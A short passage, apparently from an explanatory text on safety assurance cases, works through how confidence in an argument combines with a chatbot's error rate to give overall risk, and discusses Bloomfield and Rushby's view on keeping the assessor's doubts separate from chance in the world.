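where P is confidence in the argument. Suppose P is 98% and the chatbot gets 1% of questions wrong if its rules are faithful. If an unfaithful rule would raise that to 31%, the overall risk is 1.6%. If it would affect only employees with exactly twelve months' service and raise the rate to 1.5%, the overall risk is 1.01%.

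The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Bloomfield and Rushby treat the figure only as a supplement to the argument. They also suggest that the claim could include chance in the world, with the assessor's doubts kept outside it. In the earlier example, the claim is that the chatbot's pfd is at most 1%, and the 98% confidence in that claim reflects the assessor's doubts. The company can then check and update each number separately.
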